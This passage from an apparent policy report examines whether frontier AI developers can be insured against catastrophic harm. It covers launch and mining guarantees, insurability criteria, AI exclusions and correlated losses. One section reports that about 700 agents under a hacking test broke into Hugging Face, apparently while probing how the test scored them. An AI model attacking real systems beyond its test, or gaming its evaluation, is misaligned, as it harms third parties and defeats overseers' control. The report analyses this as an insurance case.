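Harm that takes years to appear is harder to cover. Suppose a model writes a flaw into hospital software in 2027, thieves use it to copy patient records that year, and the hospitals find out in 2031. An occurrence policy covers incidents during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives, so the 2027 insurer pays. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, so the developer needs a policy in 2031. If the developer closed in 2029, nobody pays unless it bought an extension that keeps the old policy open for late claims.

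Occurrence policies are better for victims, but insurers have feared them since asbestos. Workers breathed in the fibers in the 1950s and 1960s, and the expensive lawsuits came decades later. Trout explains that insurers struggle to prevent this kind of harm because, by the time claims arrive, it is too late for a higher premium to change anyone's behavior, and a deductible has no effect if the policyholder no longer exists. Some scholars also suspect underwriters of charging too little for such policies, since their successors will face the claims. A law could require occurrence cover to protect victims of slow harms, but lawmakers should not expect insurers to do much to prevent those harms.

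Open-weight models are hard to insure with yearly policies. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back and usually can't see what they do with it. Suppose a developer publishes a model in 2027, and in 2030 someone strips out its safeguards and uses it to attack a power grid. If the 2027 policy covers any later harm from the release, the insurer remains exposed for as long as anyone has a copy, so it will probably charge heavily or refuse to cover it. If each policy covers only attacks that happen during its own year, the developer has to keep buying cover for a model that may no longer earn anything, and the cover ends if the company closes.

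A trust fund suits this case better, because $2 billion in trust would outlast the developer. Lawmakers would still have to decide when the developer could get its money back. They would also have to decide whether the developer should be liable for what strangers do with a modified copy of its model, since a guarantee pays only for harm the developer is legally liable for.

### How the United States insures rocket launches

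Anyone conducting a licensed launch in the United States must first show that they can pay for damage to outsiders. The FAA sets the amount, called the maximum probable loss, by estimating the largest loss that is reasonably likely. For harm to the public, it sets the amount so that the chance of larger losses is less than 1 in 10 million.

The FAA calculates that sum by simulating tens of thousands of scenarios with a model like those insurers use for natural catastrophes. It counts $3 million for each casualty. The result is often around $100 million, equivalent to about 33 casualties, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by a committee from the aerospace and aviation industries.

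In 1996 the FAA estimated that a launch from a federal site had no more than about a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a casualty among the public, so a threshold of 1 in 1 million would have required no insurance. The agency thought Congress could not have intended that, so it chose a threshold of 1 in 10 million, which was not based on accident statistics. The committee wants to go back to 1 in 1 million, which would make insurance cheaper for the industry it represents. It points out that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 have not injured any uninvolved people, but that is far too few launches to test an estimate of 1 in 10 million. A regulator that set a sum for AI would also have to choose how unlikely a disaster developers should be able to pay for, and it would have no equivalent of the FAA's data on trajectories and debris.

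The launch rules also cap the insurance a company has to buy at $500 million, or at the most the world market sells at a reasonable cost if that is less. The committee thinks even $300 million to $400 million would be unreasonable, and most likely unachievable, if every launch company needed it. A $2 billion requirement for AI developers would be about 20 times the usual launch figure. If an AI law copied the launch rule, the requirement would fall to whatever insurers would sell at a reasonable price.

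Launch insurers also have to accept unusual terms. They can't refuse to pay because the launch company has gone bankrupt or has not paid its premium, and a policy can have a deductible only if the company has set the money aside. If one covered party breaks the policy's conditions, the insurer can refuse to cover that party but must still cover the others, such as the launch company's customers and contractors. A launch company that breaks the conditions could therefore lose its own cover, which gives the insurer some power to enforce them. But if only that company was liable and it had no money, its victims might go unpaid. An AI law would also have to choose between protecting victims in every case and letting insurers enforce safety conditions by refusing claims.

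Launch companies are allowed to set aside their own money or use escrow instead of buying insurance, but the FAA reports that most buy insurance. So allowing alternatives has not driven insurers out of this market, although few launch companies are as rich as Alphabet. The FAA's industry committee complains that the agency makes companies justify any alternative, and wants it to publish a list of acceptable ones, including letters of credit and surety bonds. The committee also objects that cash can stay locked up after an accident that hurt nobody, because the rules contain no clear process for releasing it. That would be a serious problem for an AI developer with $2 billion in escrow.

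The government promises to cover losses above the required amount, up to $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation since 1989, or roughly $4 billion today. According to the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the government pays only if Congress provides the money, and it does not cover the launch company's willful misconduct. The promise was due to end in September 2025, but the final text of a defense bill extended it to September 2028, as SpaceNews reported in December 2024.

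A company's own cover for an orbital launch ends about 30 days after liftoff. By then the rocket has reached orbit or come down, and the FAA can tell what it hit. A published AI model has no similar date after which it becomes harmless.

### How mining companies guarantee their cleanup

Coal companies in the United States must restore the land they mine and post a guarantee in case they fail to. These guarantees are useful evidence of what happens when a company's own promise counts as proof that it can pay. They provide little evidence about the price of insuring a rare disaster, because cleanup is a predictable cost.

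The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) that regulators held about $10.2 billion in guarantees for coal mine reclamation in 2017. Surety companies backed 76% of the total. Another $1.2 billion was in self-bonds, which relied on the coal companies' own finances, according to the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank.

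A company could qualify for self-bonding if, among other requirements, it had an A credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, reports that a company's self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. Under that rule, an AI developer would need $8 billion of tangible net worth to guarantee $2 billion. Tangible net worth excludes assets such as patents and goodwill, so a developer with a very high market value could still fail the test.

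The coal test left the public exposed to losses. Courthouse News reported that three of the largest coal companies had gone bankrupt since 2015 and that states risked having to pay for the cleanup. A company stops qualifying for self-bonding when its finances deteriorate, which is when regulators most need the bond, and by then a surety may not want to sell it a replacement.

An environmental group argued that Congress and the states should end self-bonding while the remaining self-bonded companies had good credit and could afford surety bonds, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*. Industry representatives denied that the practice threatened public funds. The GAO compared coal with other mining, oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that federal rules allow self-bonding only for surface coal mining.

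The surety behind a bond might not be able to pay. IEEFA reads the GAO's report as a warning that surety companies might not have enough money if a sharp downturn ruined many mines at once. States can also let mine operators join a common pool, which may combine bonds with taxes on coal production, according to GAO's *Surface Coal Mining*.

Even a sound guarantee can be too small. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, it left a bond of less than $10 million, and cleaning up the mine's polluted water has since cost more than $150 million. A mine's cleanup bill grows as digging continues, so somebody has to keep checking whether the bond still covers it. The risk from an AI model can also grow after release, as more people use it or discover what it can do, so somebody would have to keep checking whether a $2 billion guarantee was still enough.

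Mining regulators have not always known whether the guarantees they hold are sufficient. In 2018 the US Forest Service held $251 million in guarantees for hardrock mines. The GAO found that Forest Service headquarters could not tell whether that was enough, because the records were in more than 500 paper files in 14 states.

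## What makes a risk insurable, and how AI catastrophes measure up

A developer can meet an insurance requirement with an outside policy only if some insurer will sell one, and insurers refuse some risks at any price. Explanations of which risks they refuse often start with a checklist that Baruch Berliner, of the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982.

### Berliner's criteria

Berliner's tests follow from how insurance makes money. An insurer with 10,000 similar houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a year, expects about 100 fires and will almost never have fewer than 70 or more than 130, so it can set a premium that covers its claims. An insurer with five frontier developers, each with a 1% chance of a disaster in a year, pays nothing in about 95 years out of 100. In the other five it pays out at least one full policy, which would use up 20 years of premiums if it charged only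 its expected cost.

*Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) sets out nine tests of insurability from Berliner's work. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces Berliner's list to six for use on AI risks.

| Berliner's test | What it asks | Nearest of the six AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses strike independently, with chances the insurer can estimate? | Randomness, independence and assessability |
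| Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst single event? | Bounded maximum loss |
| Average loss | Is the typical loss moderate? | Assessability |
| Loss exposure | Are there enough similar risks to pool? | Assessability |
| Information | Are moral hazard and adverse selection modest? | No intentional act or moral hazard |
| Premium | Does it cover the insurer's costs at a price buyers can afford? | Economic feasibility |
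| Limit | Is the most the policy pays acceptable to both sides? | Bounded maximum loss |
| Public policy | Does the cover fit society's values? | No intentional act or moral hazard |
| Legal restrictions | Does the law allow the cover? | None |

Berliner's test of loss exposure was whether losses are frequent. Biener and Eling argue that frequent losses are expensive to handle, and test the number of risks in the pool instead. Frontier developers do badly on both tests, because large losses have been rare and there are only a handful of developers. This is harder to see in the six-test version, where pool size is part of whether the insurer can assess the risk.

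### Three AI risks against the six tests

Leung and colleagues score false statements by chatbots as passing all six tests. They do not score an attack on a power grid or an engineered pandemic, but the same questions apply. In the table, the policyholder is the company running the chatbot for false statements and the model's developer for the other two risks.

| Test | Chatbot's false statement | AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Engineered pandemic |
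|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness: is the loss an accident for the policyholder? | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Assessability: can the insurer estimate how likely and how large it is? | Mostly | Barely | Barely |
| Independence: do losses strike one customer at a time? | Mostly | No | No |
| Bounded maximum: is there a worst case the insurer can survive? | Yes | Only with a low limit | Only with a low limit |
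| Economic feasibility: is there a price both sides accept? | Yes | Perhaps, for a low limit | Perhaps, for a very low limit |
| No intentional act or moral hazard: does the policyholder still try to avoid the loss? | Mostly | Depends on inspection | Depends on inspection |

Losses from chatbot errors range from trivial to large. Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot invented for a grieving passenger. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary falsely stated that the state was suing it, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. An insurer can handle both kinds of loss because the deductible leaves small losses with the policyholder and the limit caps what the insurer pays on large ones. Claims from different companies are mostly unrelated, although a fault in a model that thousands of them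 use could produce many claims at once.

Insurance can cover a deliberate attack on a power grid because insurers judge intent from the policyholder's side, which is why a burglary policy pays for theft. If criminals used a model to break into a utility and caused a blackout costing the region $50 billion, this would be an accident for the developer unless it wanted the attack or knew that harm was practically certain. The other tests of insurability are harder to pass. A blackout produces claims from homes, shops and factories at the same time, and many of them are customers of the same insurers. The insurer would also have to estimate how often attackers will try, how much the model helps them, and whether a court would hold the developer liable for what they did.

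No insurer could promise to cover all the losses from an engineered pandemic as costly as COVID-19, which cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. But an insurer could sell a developer a $1 billion policy covering its share of the liability, because the limit caps the insurer's loss however many people fall ill. If the chance of a payout were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected cost would be $1 million a year. After a disaster the size of COVID-19, the policy would pay victims about 6 cents for every $1,000 of loss.

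Berliner has a separate test for the policy limit, which has to be low enough for the insurer to accept and high enough for the cover to be worth having. Leung and colleagues fold the limit into their test of a bounded maximum loss, so a policy could pass by paying almost nothing. Such a policy would hardly compensate anyone, so the case for requiring it would rest on the insurer having enough money at stake to inspect the developer.

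### How insurers' products sort AI threats

Leung and colleagues also tried to map which AI threats insurers already cover. They compared 55 threats, mostly from public catalogs of security weaknesses in AI systems, with 26 insurance items: 14 policies or add-ons for AI, six ordinary types of business insurance, and six exclusions. Three people independently coded every pairing of a threat with an item, using language models to find sources and check consistency, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team declares no financial interest in the insurers it studied.

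| What the insurer's public position is | Pairings | Share of pairings with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: the product claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent: the policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

The 52.7% figure does not mean that insurers cover half of all AI risk. The coders had few contracts to read, so they counted a peril as covered if a web page named it, and Leung and colleagues call the result an upper bound. Each pairing also counts once, however much insurance it represents, so a start-up's policy with a few customers weighs as much as the whole market for ordinary cyber insurance. More than half the items on the list are AI products, so a high share of affirmative cover was likely from the start.

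The team coded some exclusions conservatively. It counted Verisk's standard exclusion as removing three threats, the only ones that directly fitted its public wording, although a broad reading would remove many more. One exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley accounts for 39 of the 91 excluded pairings.

Insurers most readily cover false statements, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, biased decisions and drift. Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy when the world no longer resembles a model's training data. Policies are silent on other threats, including attacks that run up a company's computing bill and AI tools with no record of their origins.

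Three other threats fall outside the usual categories. The first is data theft through AI agents that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out, a combination that attackers can exploit. Leung and colleagues think the owner should remove one of these abilities before looking for insurance. The second is companies lying about their use of AI, which insurers treat like any other deliberate deception. The third is the failure of a model that many customers depend on. Leung and colleagues consider only this one a new problem for insurance, because the customers' losses would not be independent.

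These results reveal little about the disasters that an insurance requirement targets. The list of threats omits engineered pandemics, and its closest entry to an attack on a power grid is the general "AI offensive operations". Even for everyday threats, cover does not closely match the harm. A companion study by most of the same team compared the map with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

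### The spread of exclusions

Many insurers have started to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) published optional exclusions in July 2025 that took effect in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures someone, damages property or defames a competitor. The broadest exclusion removes coverage for all three kinds of claim if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one removes only defamation and similar claims, and another applies to finished products and completed work.

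The exclusion's scope depends heavily on the words "arising out of". Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim. The definition of generative AI is also broad, covering any system trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*.

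Some insurers have sought broader exclusions than the standard forms provide. The Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely contains it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions yet. An insurer can therefore seek the option to exclude AI risks without having removed its customers' cover.

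The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. According to Rosanes, it found 4,078 AI exclusion records in state filings up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Each record covers one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states probably appears 40 times. The records also don't show how many policies carry the exclusion. The count leaves out insurers that operate outside the states' ordinary licensing system, so it may miss part of the trend. Trades Coverage stands to gain if contractors worry about gaps in their cover, but the filings are public.

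Most of these exclusions apply to builders, shops and other users of AI. An insurer selling a frontier developer a policy under a new law would negotiate separate wording. But the exclusions could still lead to more lawsuits against the developer. For example, a hospital's liability insurer might refuse to pay for injuries caused by an AI system because of an AI exclusion. If the hospital couldn't pay either, the injured patients would have more reason to sue the company that built the model.

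### Silent cover

A policy written without AI in mind may still have to pay for harm that AI causes. Insurers call this silent cover, and it means they have taken on a risk without charging for it. For example, a cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI tool, and a professional liability policy might pay for bad advice that a consultant got from a chatbot and passed on to a client.

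Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, victims claimed on policies that did not mention hacking. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then made its members state clearly whether a policy covered cyber losses. Businesses that lost cyber cover in their general policies could buy a separate cyber policy. Trades Coverage found no comparable AI policy for contractors from a state-licensed insurer.

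AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that "the vast majority" of the risk from AI agents is now silently covered by cyber, professional and general liability policies. Its many contributors include Weil and people from Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Trout takes responsibility for every claim. As evidence that insurers underestimate the risk, the report notes that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. AIUC sells the alternative to silent cover, so it benefits if these findings alarm insurers.

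The finding by Leung and colleagues that only 27.5% of positions are silent can be consistent with AIUC's claim, because they count types of threat and product, while AIUC's claim is about how much risk insurers carry. A few silent types of policy could account for most of the money at risk, since far more businesses own cyber or general liability insurance than own an AI policy. But Trout and colleagues also urge insurers to start tracking their AI exposure, so "the vast majority" is a judgment for now.

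Lawyers disagree about how much this silent cover is worth. Jones Day (2026), a law firm advising companies that claim on their insurance, argues that existing policies may pay for many AI losses, including business interruption when a logistics system fails, a reading that benefits its clients. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that silent cover is starting to disappear as policies are renewed. The law firm Fenwick adds that insurers often narrow cover through revised definitions or application questions instead of an obvious AI exclusion. If so, part of the silent cover that AIUC worries about may disappear before anyone has measured it, and some policyholders will find out only when they claim.

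### The Hugging Face breach as an insurance claim

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test because it was a real incident involving a frontier developer and agents that had not been released to the public. It was far smaller than a catastrophe, so it shows how insurance might handle the kind of accident that could precede one.

An insurer would first ask whether the loss was accidental, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, but such tests do not normally target real companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. If OpenAI did not expect the attack, it was probably an accident in the insurer's sense, even though the agents acted with a purpose.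 It would be harder to argue that a second breach through the same weakness was unexpected.

It is less certain that OpenAI would legally owe anything. Unless a court applied strict liability, Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless in containing its agents. US courts also often reject negligence claims between strangers when the only harm is financial, and a computer break-in may cause no physical damage. OpenAI might choose to compensate Hugging Face anyway, but its liability insurer would not have to contribute.

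Measuring the loss would be the easiest part. Insurers regularly add up the costs of investigating a breach, rebuilding systems, notifying customers and replacing lost income, though the value of any copied data would be harder to settle. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would be harder to insure because some states, including New York and California, bar insurers from paying punitive damages. Such bans fall under Berliner's legal test, which the six-test version omits. A law based on Weil's proposal would have to override them for insurance premiums to reflect the risk of near misses.

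Several policies might respond, and each has a gap.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber insurance | Its own recovery costs and lost income | It pays up to its limit, then the insurer may try to recover from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's general liability | Injury and physical damage to others | Standard wording does not treat data as physical property, and an AI exclusion might apply |
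| OpenAI's technology errors and omissions | Mistakes in products and services for customers | Hugging Face was not the customer for the test |
| OpenAI's cyber insurance | Attacks on OpenAI's own systems and claims that follow | The attack came from OpenAI's side |
| A specialist AI policy | Errors by AI agents | The wording may cover agents at work for customers and not agents under test |

Leung and colleagues describe a similar problem with data thefts that spread through a connected AI sales tool. One such theft could count as a cyber event, an agent failure and an excluded general liability claim at once, leaving the insurers to argue over who pays what.

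The policy would also have to define what counts as a single event. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose the damage was $20 million and the policy had a $1 million deductible per event. If the whole attack was one event, the insurer would pay $19 million. If each agent's intrusion was a separate event, the average loss would be about $29,000, below the deductible, and the insurer might pay nothing. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies spell out what ties losses together into one event, and a law that made insurance compulsory would need to do the same.

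The breach therefore meets most of Berliner's criteria for insurability. An insurer could probably have covered it if a policy for accidents during testing had existed.

### Why one insurer covers what another refuses

Insurers differ on which AI risks they will cover. Leung and colleagues found eight products that claim to cover a chatbot's false statements, while Berkley's exclusion removes that coverage. Since the hazard is the same, the difference must lie with the insurers. Some hold more capital, know the technology better or hope to win customers early. Others may not think the premiums are worth the trouble.

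In *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, Berliner (1984) explained that an insurer sets its own limits of insurability when it chooses its business policy. It decides what chance of ruin it will tolerate, then sells cover up to that limit. If it picks its customers better, charges enough or buys more reinsurance, its chance of ruin falls and it can sell more. A new risk can therefore become insurable even if it has not become safer.

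Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover for AI agents with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and standards. But they warn that agents' abilities are growing faster than their reliability, which makes agents harder to insure. For biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems, they expect ordinary insurance to fall short and propose special institutions, including a mutual for frontier developers. If they are right, a mandate could not rely on ordinary insurers to carry the worst risks.

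If a law required developers to insure against "all catastrophic harm", insurers would have to guess what they were covering. A requirement for $500 million of cover for accidents during training, testing and use would be closer to what insurers already sell, though they might still refuse. An insurer might accept the same limit for a pandemic, because it would know the most it could lose, but nearly all of the harm would remain uninsured.

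## Correlated losses and the limits of insurance capital

A $500 million limit caps what an insurer can lose on one developer, but several developers could have disasters in the same year. Losses are correlated when they tend to hit many policies together. The more correlated the losses, the more capital (money beyond what it expects to owe) an insurer needs to provide the same amount of cover.

### Why pooling fails when losses move together

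Insurers pool risks because the average loss over many policies is steadier than the loss on any one of them. Suppose an insurer has n equal policies. The loss on each has a standard deviation of s, a measure of how far it typically strays from the expected figure. Every pair of policies has a correlation of r, which is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always strike together. The average loss per policy then has a standard deviation of

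s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

The formula comes from the variance of the total loss, which is the square of its standard deviation. The individual policies contribute ns² to this variance, and the correlations between pairs of policies contribute n(n − 1)rs². Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy, and taking the square root gives the formula.

If an insurer covers n houses whose losses are independent and each have standard deviation s, the average loss per house has standard deviation s/√n, which is 1% of s for 10,000 houses. If each pair of losses instead has a positive correlation r, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below s√r, however many policies the insurer adds. With a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation for 10,000 houses is about 10% of s, the same as for about 99 independent houses.

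The table applies the formula to five frontier developers, each with a 1% annual chance of a disaster that uses up its full coverage.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average loss | If one developer has a disaster, the chance that a given rival does too | Independent policies that would pool equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45s | 1% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.77s | 50.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.96s | 90.1% | 1.1 |

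Correlation raises the capital an insurer needs by more than it raises the standard deviation of its losses. Suppose an insurer sells each of the five developers a $500 million policy and wants enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 500. If the disasters are independent, $500 million is enough, because two developers would have disasters in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose half of each developer's risk comes from causes that would strike all five, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. The insurer then has to pay all five policies in the same year about once in 200 years, so it needs $2.5 billion. Its expected loss is $25 million a year in both cases.

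Investors expect a return for putting capital at risk. If they want 8% a year, the insurer has to collect $40 million a year for capital when the disasters are independent and $200 million when they are not. With the expected loss included, the rate rises from 2.6% of the limit to 9%. The higher rate is within the 6% to 10% that Trout expects insurers to charge, so a high price would not prove that insurers think a disaster is likely.

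The calculation overstates how much capital large insurers need, however, because it assumes they set aside separate capital for AI. An insurer that keeps $2.5 billion against hurricanes can rely on the same money for its AI policies, provided that a hurricane and an AI disaster are unlikely to happen at the same time. This is the best reason to think the industry could insure a handful of developers. It also means that a large insurer should worry less about correlation between developers than about correlation between an AI disaster and everything else on its books.

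### Where the correlation comes from

An AI developer's insurer may also cover many of the people an AI disaster would harm. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose a flaw in one provider's model lets attackers take over agents at 5,000 companies, and each company loses $1 million. The provider's liability insurer would pay at most its policy limit, say $500 million. But the companies' own insurers might owe them $5 billion under cyber and other ordinary policies, and some of those insurers may also insure the provider.

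Insurers often can't foresee correlated losses. According to Hindustan Times, the large insurance broker Aon says that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is silent cover. AllMind AI's *AI is too risky to insure*, a digest of news reports, relays the industry's view that insurers could absorb a single loss, which Aon put at $400 million, but not thousands at once.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, the losses that customers suffer when an upstream model provider fails. The exclusion would stop such losses from accumulating in ordinary policies. But it would also give the 5,000 companies more reason to sue the provider, and they would all be claiming on one policy with one limit.

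Several developers could have disasters in the same year if they share a weakness. They train models in similar ways, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and run much of the same open-source software. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also defeat another's. Cyber insurers already worry about such shared dependence. Failures at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure have contributed to recent near misses, in which one fault could have produced many claims at once, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose PC Industrys Glass Jaw*.

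Court rulings could also correlate losses. If a court ruled that training a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, plaintiffs suing any developer would cite the ruling, and insurers that had priced their policies for negligence would owe more on all those policies.

One developer's disaster could also make a second that year less likely, because rivals might pause their riskiest work or regulators might make them. Nobody has the data to calculate r for frontier developers, so 0.5 and 0.9 are illustrations. Any r above about 0.2 would require the insurer in the example to hold $2.5 billion instead of $500 million.

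Insurers' investments are another source of correlation. Insurers hold mostly bonds but also shares, and any fund that tracks the US stock market is heavily invested in AI companies. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion of capital has $1 billion in AI shares, and an AI disaster makes them fall by 40%. The insurer loses $400 million on its investments in the same month that it owes $500 million on the developer's policy.

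The damage could spread further if insurers then stopped selling cover. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which a catastrophe causes about $100 billion of direct damage, then erases several trillion dollars of economic output by setting off a slowdown and a sudden withdrawal of insurers. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and AIUC would benefit if insurers took it seriously. But Trout and colleagues compare it to a real precedent, the months after the September 11 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover and building projects stalled.

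### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

People who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 put OpenAI's cover at about $300 million. The newspaper also reported that insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover for AI risks and that OpenAI was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. OpenAI said that it had insurance but no captive insurer, according to Aggregoctt's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, an unofficial repost of a press article. The company has grown a lot since then, and its cover may have grown too.

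The extent of Anthropic's cover is less clear. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training its models on pirated books, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Anthropic's insurers would not cover the full settlement, whether because of limits or exclusions, even though the case did not involve a safety catastrophe.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In it, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to insure it, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also calls the market for AI insurance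 "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review. These liabilities could come from misuse by outsiders, the models' own behavior and their use in high-risk settings.

The filing contains other signs of strain. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, and that the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising.

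Companies have good reason to overstate risks in a prospectus, because investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list fills nearly a third of a 335-page document. The sentence about the insurance industry gives no size of disaster and no amount of capital, so it is weak evidence about what insurers could cover, but better evidence that Anthropic does not count on insurance in the worst cases. Opponents of an insurance requirement could quote it to argue that developers cannot comply, and supporters could quote it to argue that much of the danger falls on the public.

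Anthropic now has far more money than any insurer is likely to promise it. On September 30, 2026, it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, about $132 billion in total, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). It then priced its shares at $83, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), so the 801 million shares it originally planned to sell would raise more than $66 billion. The $20 billion that Trout treats as the ceiling for one company's private cover would have added about 15% to what Anthropic held in September.

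But the company has also promised to spend about $452 billion on computing before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year if spread evenly. If a disaster stopped its revenue, $132 billion would last about 15 months at that rate, and suppliers would be competing with victims for it. Liability insurance pays only people with claims for harm, so even a modest policy gives victims some money that suppliers cannot take.

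### How the capacity estimates fit together

Published figures for the cover a developer could buy range from $50 million to $20 billion, partly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | Munich Re's limit on one policy for errors by AI models | On sale |
| About $300 million | OpenAI's total cover for emerging AI risks | Reported in 2025 |
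| About $500 million | The point past which Trout doubts insurers would sell much more to one developer without government help | Estimate |
| Billions of dollars | The total cover that Trout and colleagues think a business could buy for AI agents by 2030 | Goal, if insurers cooperate |
| About $20 billion | The most Trout thinks private insurers could ever sell to one company | Estimate |

Large companies buy their cover in layers from several insurers, an arrangement brokers call a tower. One insurer pays the first $50 million of a claim, another pays the next $50 million, and so on. Munich Re's limit is therefore the size of one layer, while OpenAI's $300 million is the total for a whole tower. At $50 million a layer, a $500 million tower needs ten insurers and a $20 billion tower needs 400.

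People who sell AI insurance agree that the larger insurance towers do not exist yet. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, a British firm that insures AI risks, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", as Hindustan Times reported. Nick Studer, who heads the brokerage arm of Marsh, said there was too little capacity for every part of the risk created by the AI boom, though he added that this was changing. Both men would earn money from a bigger market, but it seems unlikely that sellers would invent a shortage. Specialist insurers put the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

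By 2025, US property and casualty insurers had more than $1 trillion of capital, which they usually call surplus, and the world's reinsurers had more than $700 billion. The two totals add up to around $1.7 trillion, though they overlap somewhat.

Trout's $20 billion is only about 1% of that, and insurers often risk a larger share of their capital on a single hurricane season, so his ceiling is not absurd as an estimate of what the industry could bear. But that capital already backs policies on homes, cars and factories, and no one can direct all of it at one customer. Reaching $20 billion would require most of the world's large insurers to share the same developer's risk, while many of them are trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

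Lawmakers also cannot assume that insurers could provide the $20 billion ceiling to every developer. If five companies each bought that much cover, insurers would have $100 billion at stake, about 6% of their combined capital. This would be manageable if disasters were independent, because insurers would almost never owe more than $20 billion in one year. If disasters were highly correlated, insurers would have to be ready to lose the full $100 billion while also facing claims from the developers' customers. The $500 million and $20 billion estimates are compatible, since the first is for what the present market would sell and the second is for what a reorganized market could bear. But a requirement that covered every frontier developer would probably have to be set below $20 billion each.

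The insurance industry could survive a disaster that cost it $100 billion, though some companies might fail. A repeat of COVID-19 would cost the United States alone more than nine times the industry's combined capital. Anthropic's warning about the industry as a whole is therefore right for societal-scale losses but probably wrong for a catastrophic loss of a few billion dollars, where the obstacle is insurers' willingness to provide coverage more than their capital. CSIS likewise recommends preparing a federal backstop only for correlated, catastrophic AI losses that the private market cannot absorb.

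Insurers' willingness to cover AI can change. Semafor compares AI to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers with little experience lost heavily, then raised prices, narrowed coverage and built better models. Trout and colleagues doubt that AI will follow the same course. Insurers usually start with small limits and raise them as claims data accumulates, but the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims involve agents with different capabilities from those being insured now.

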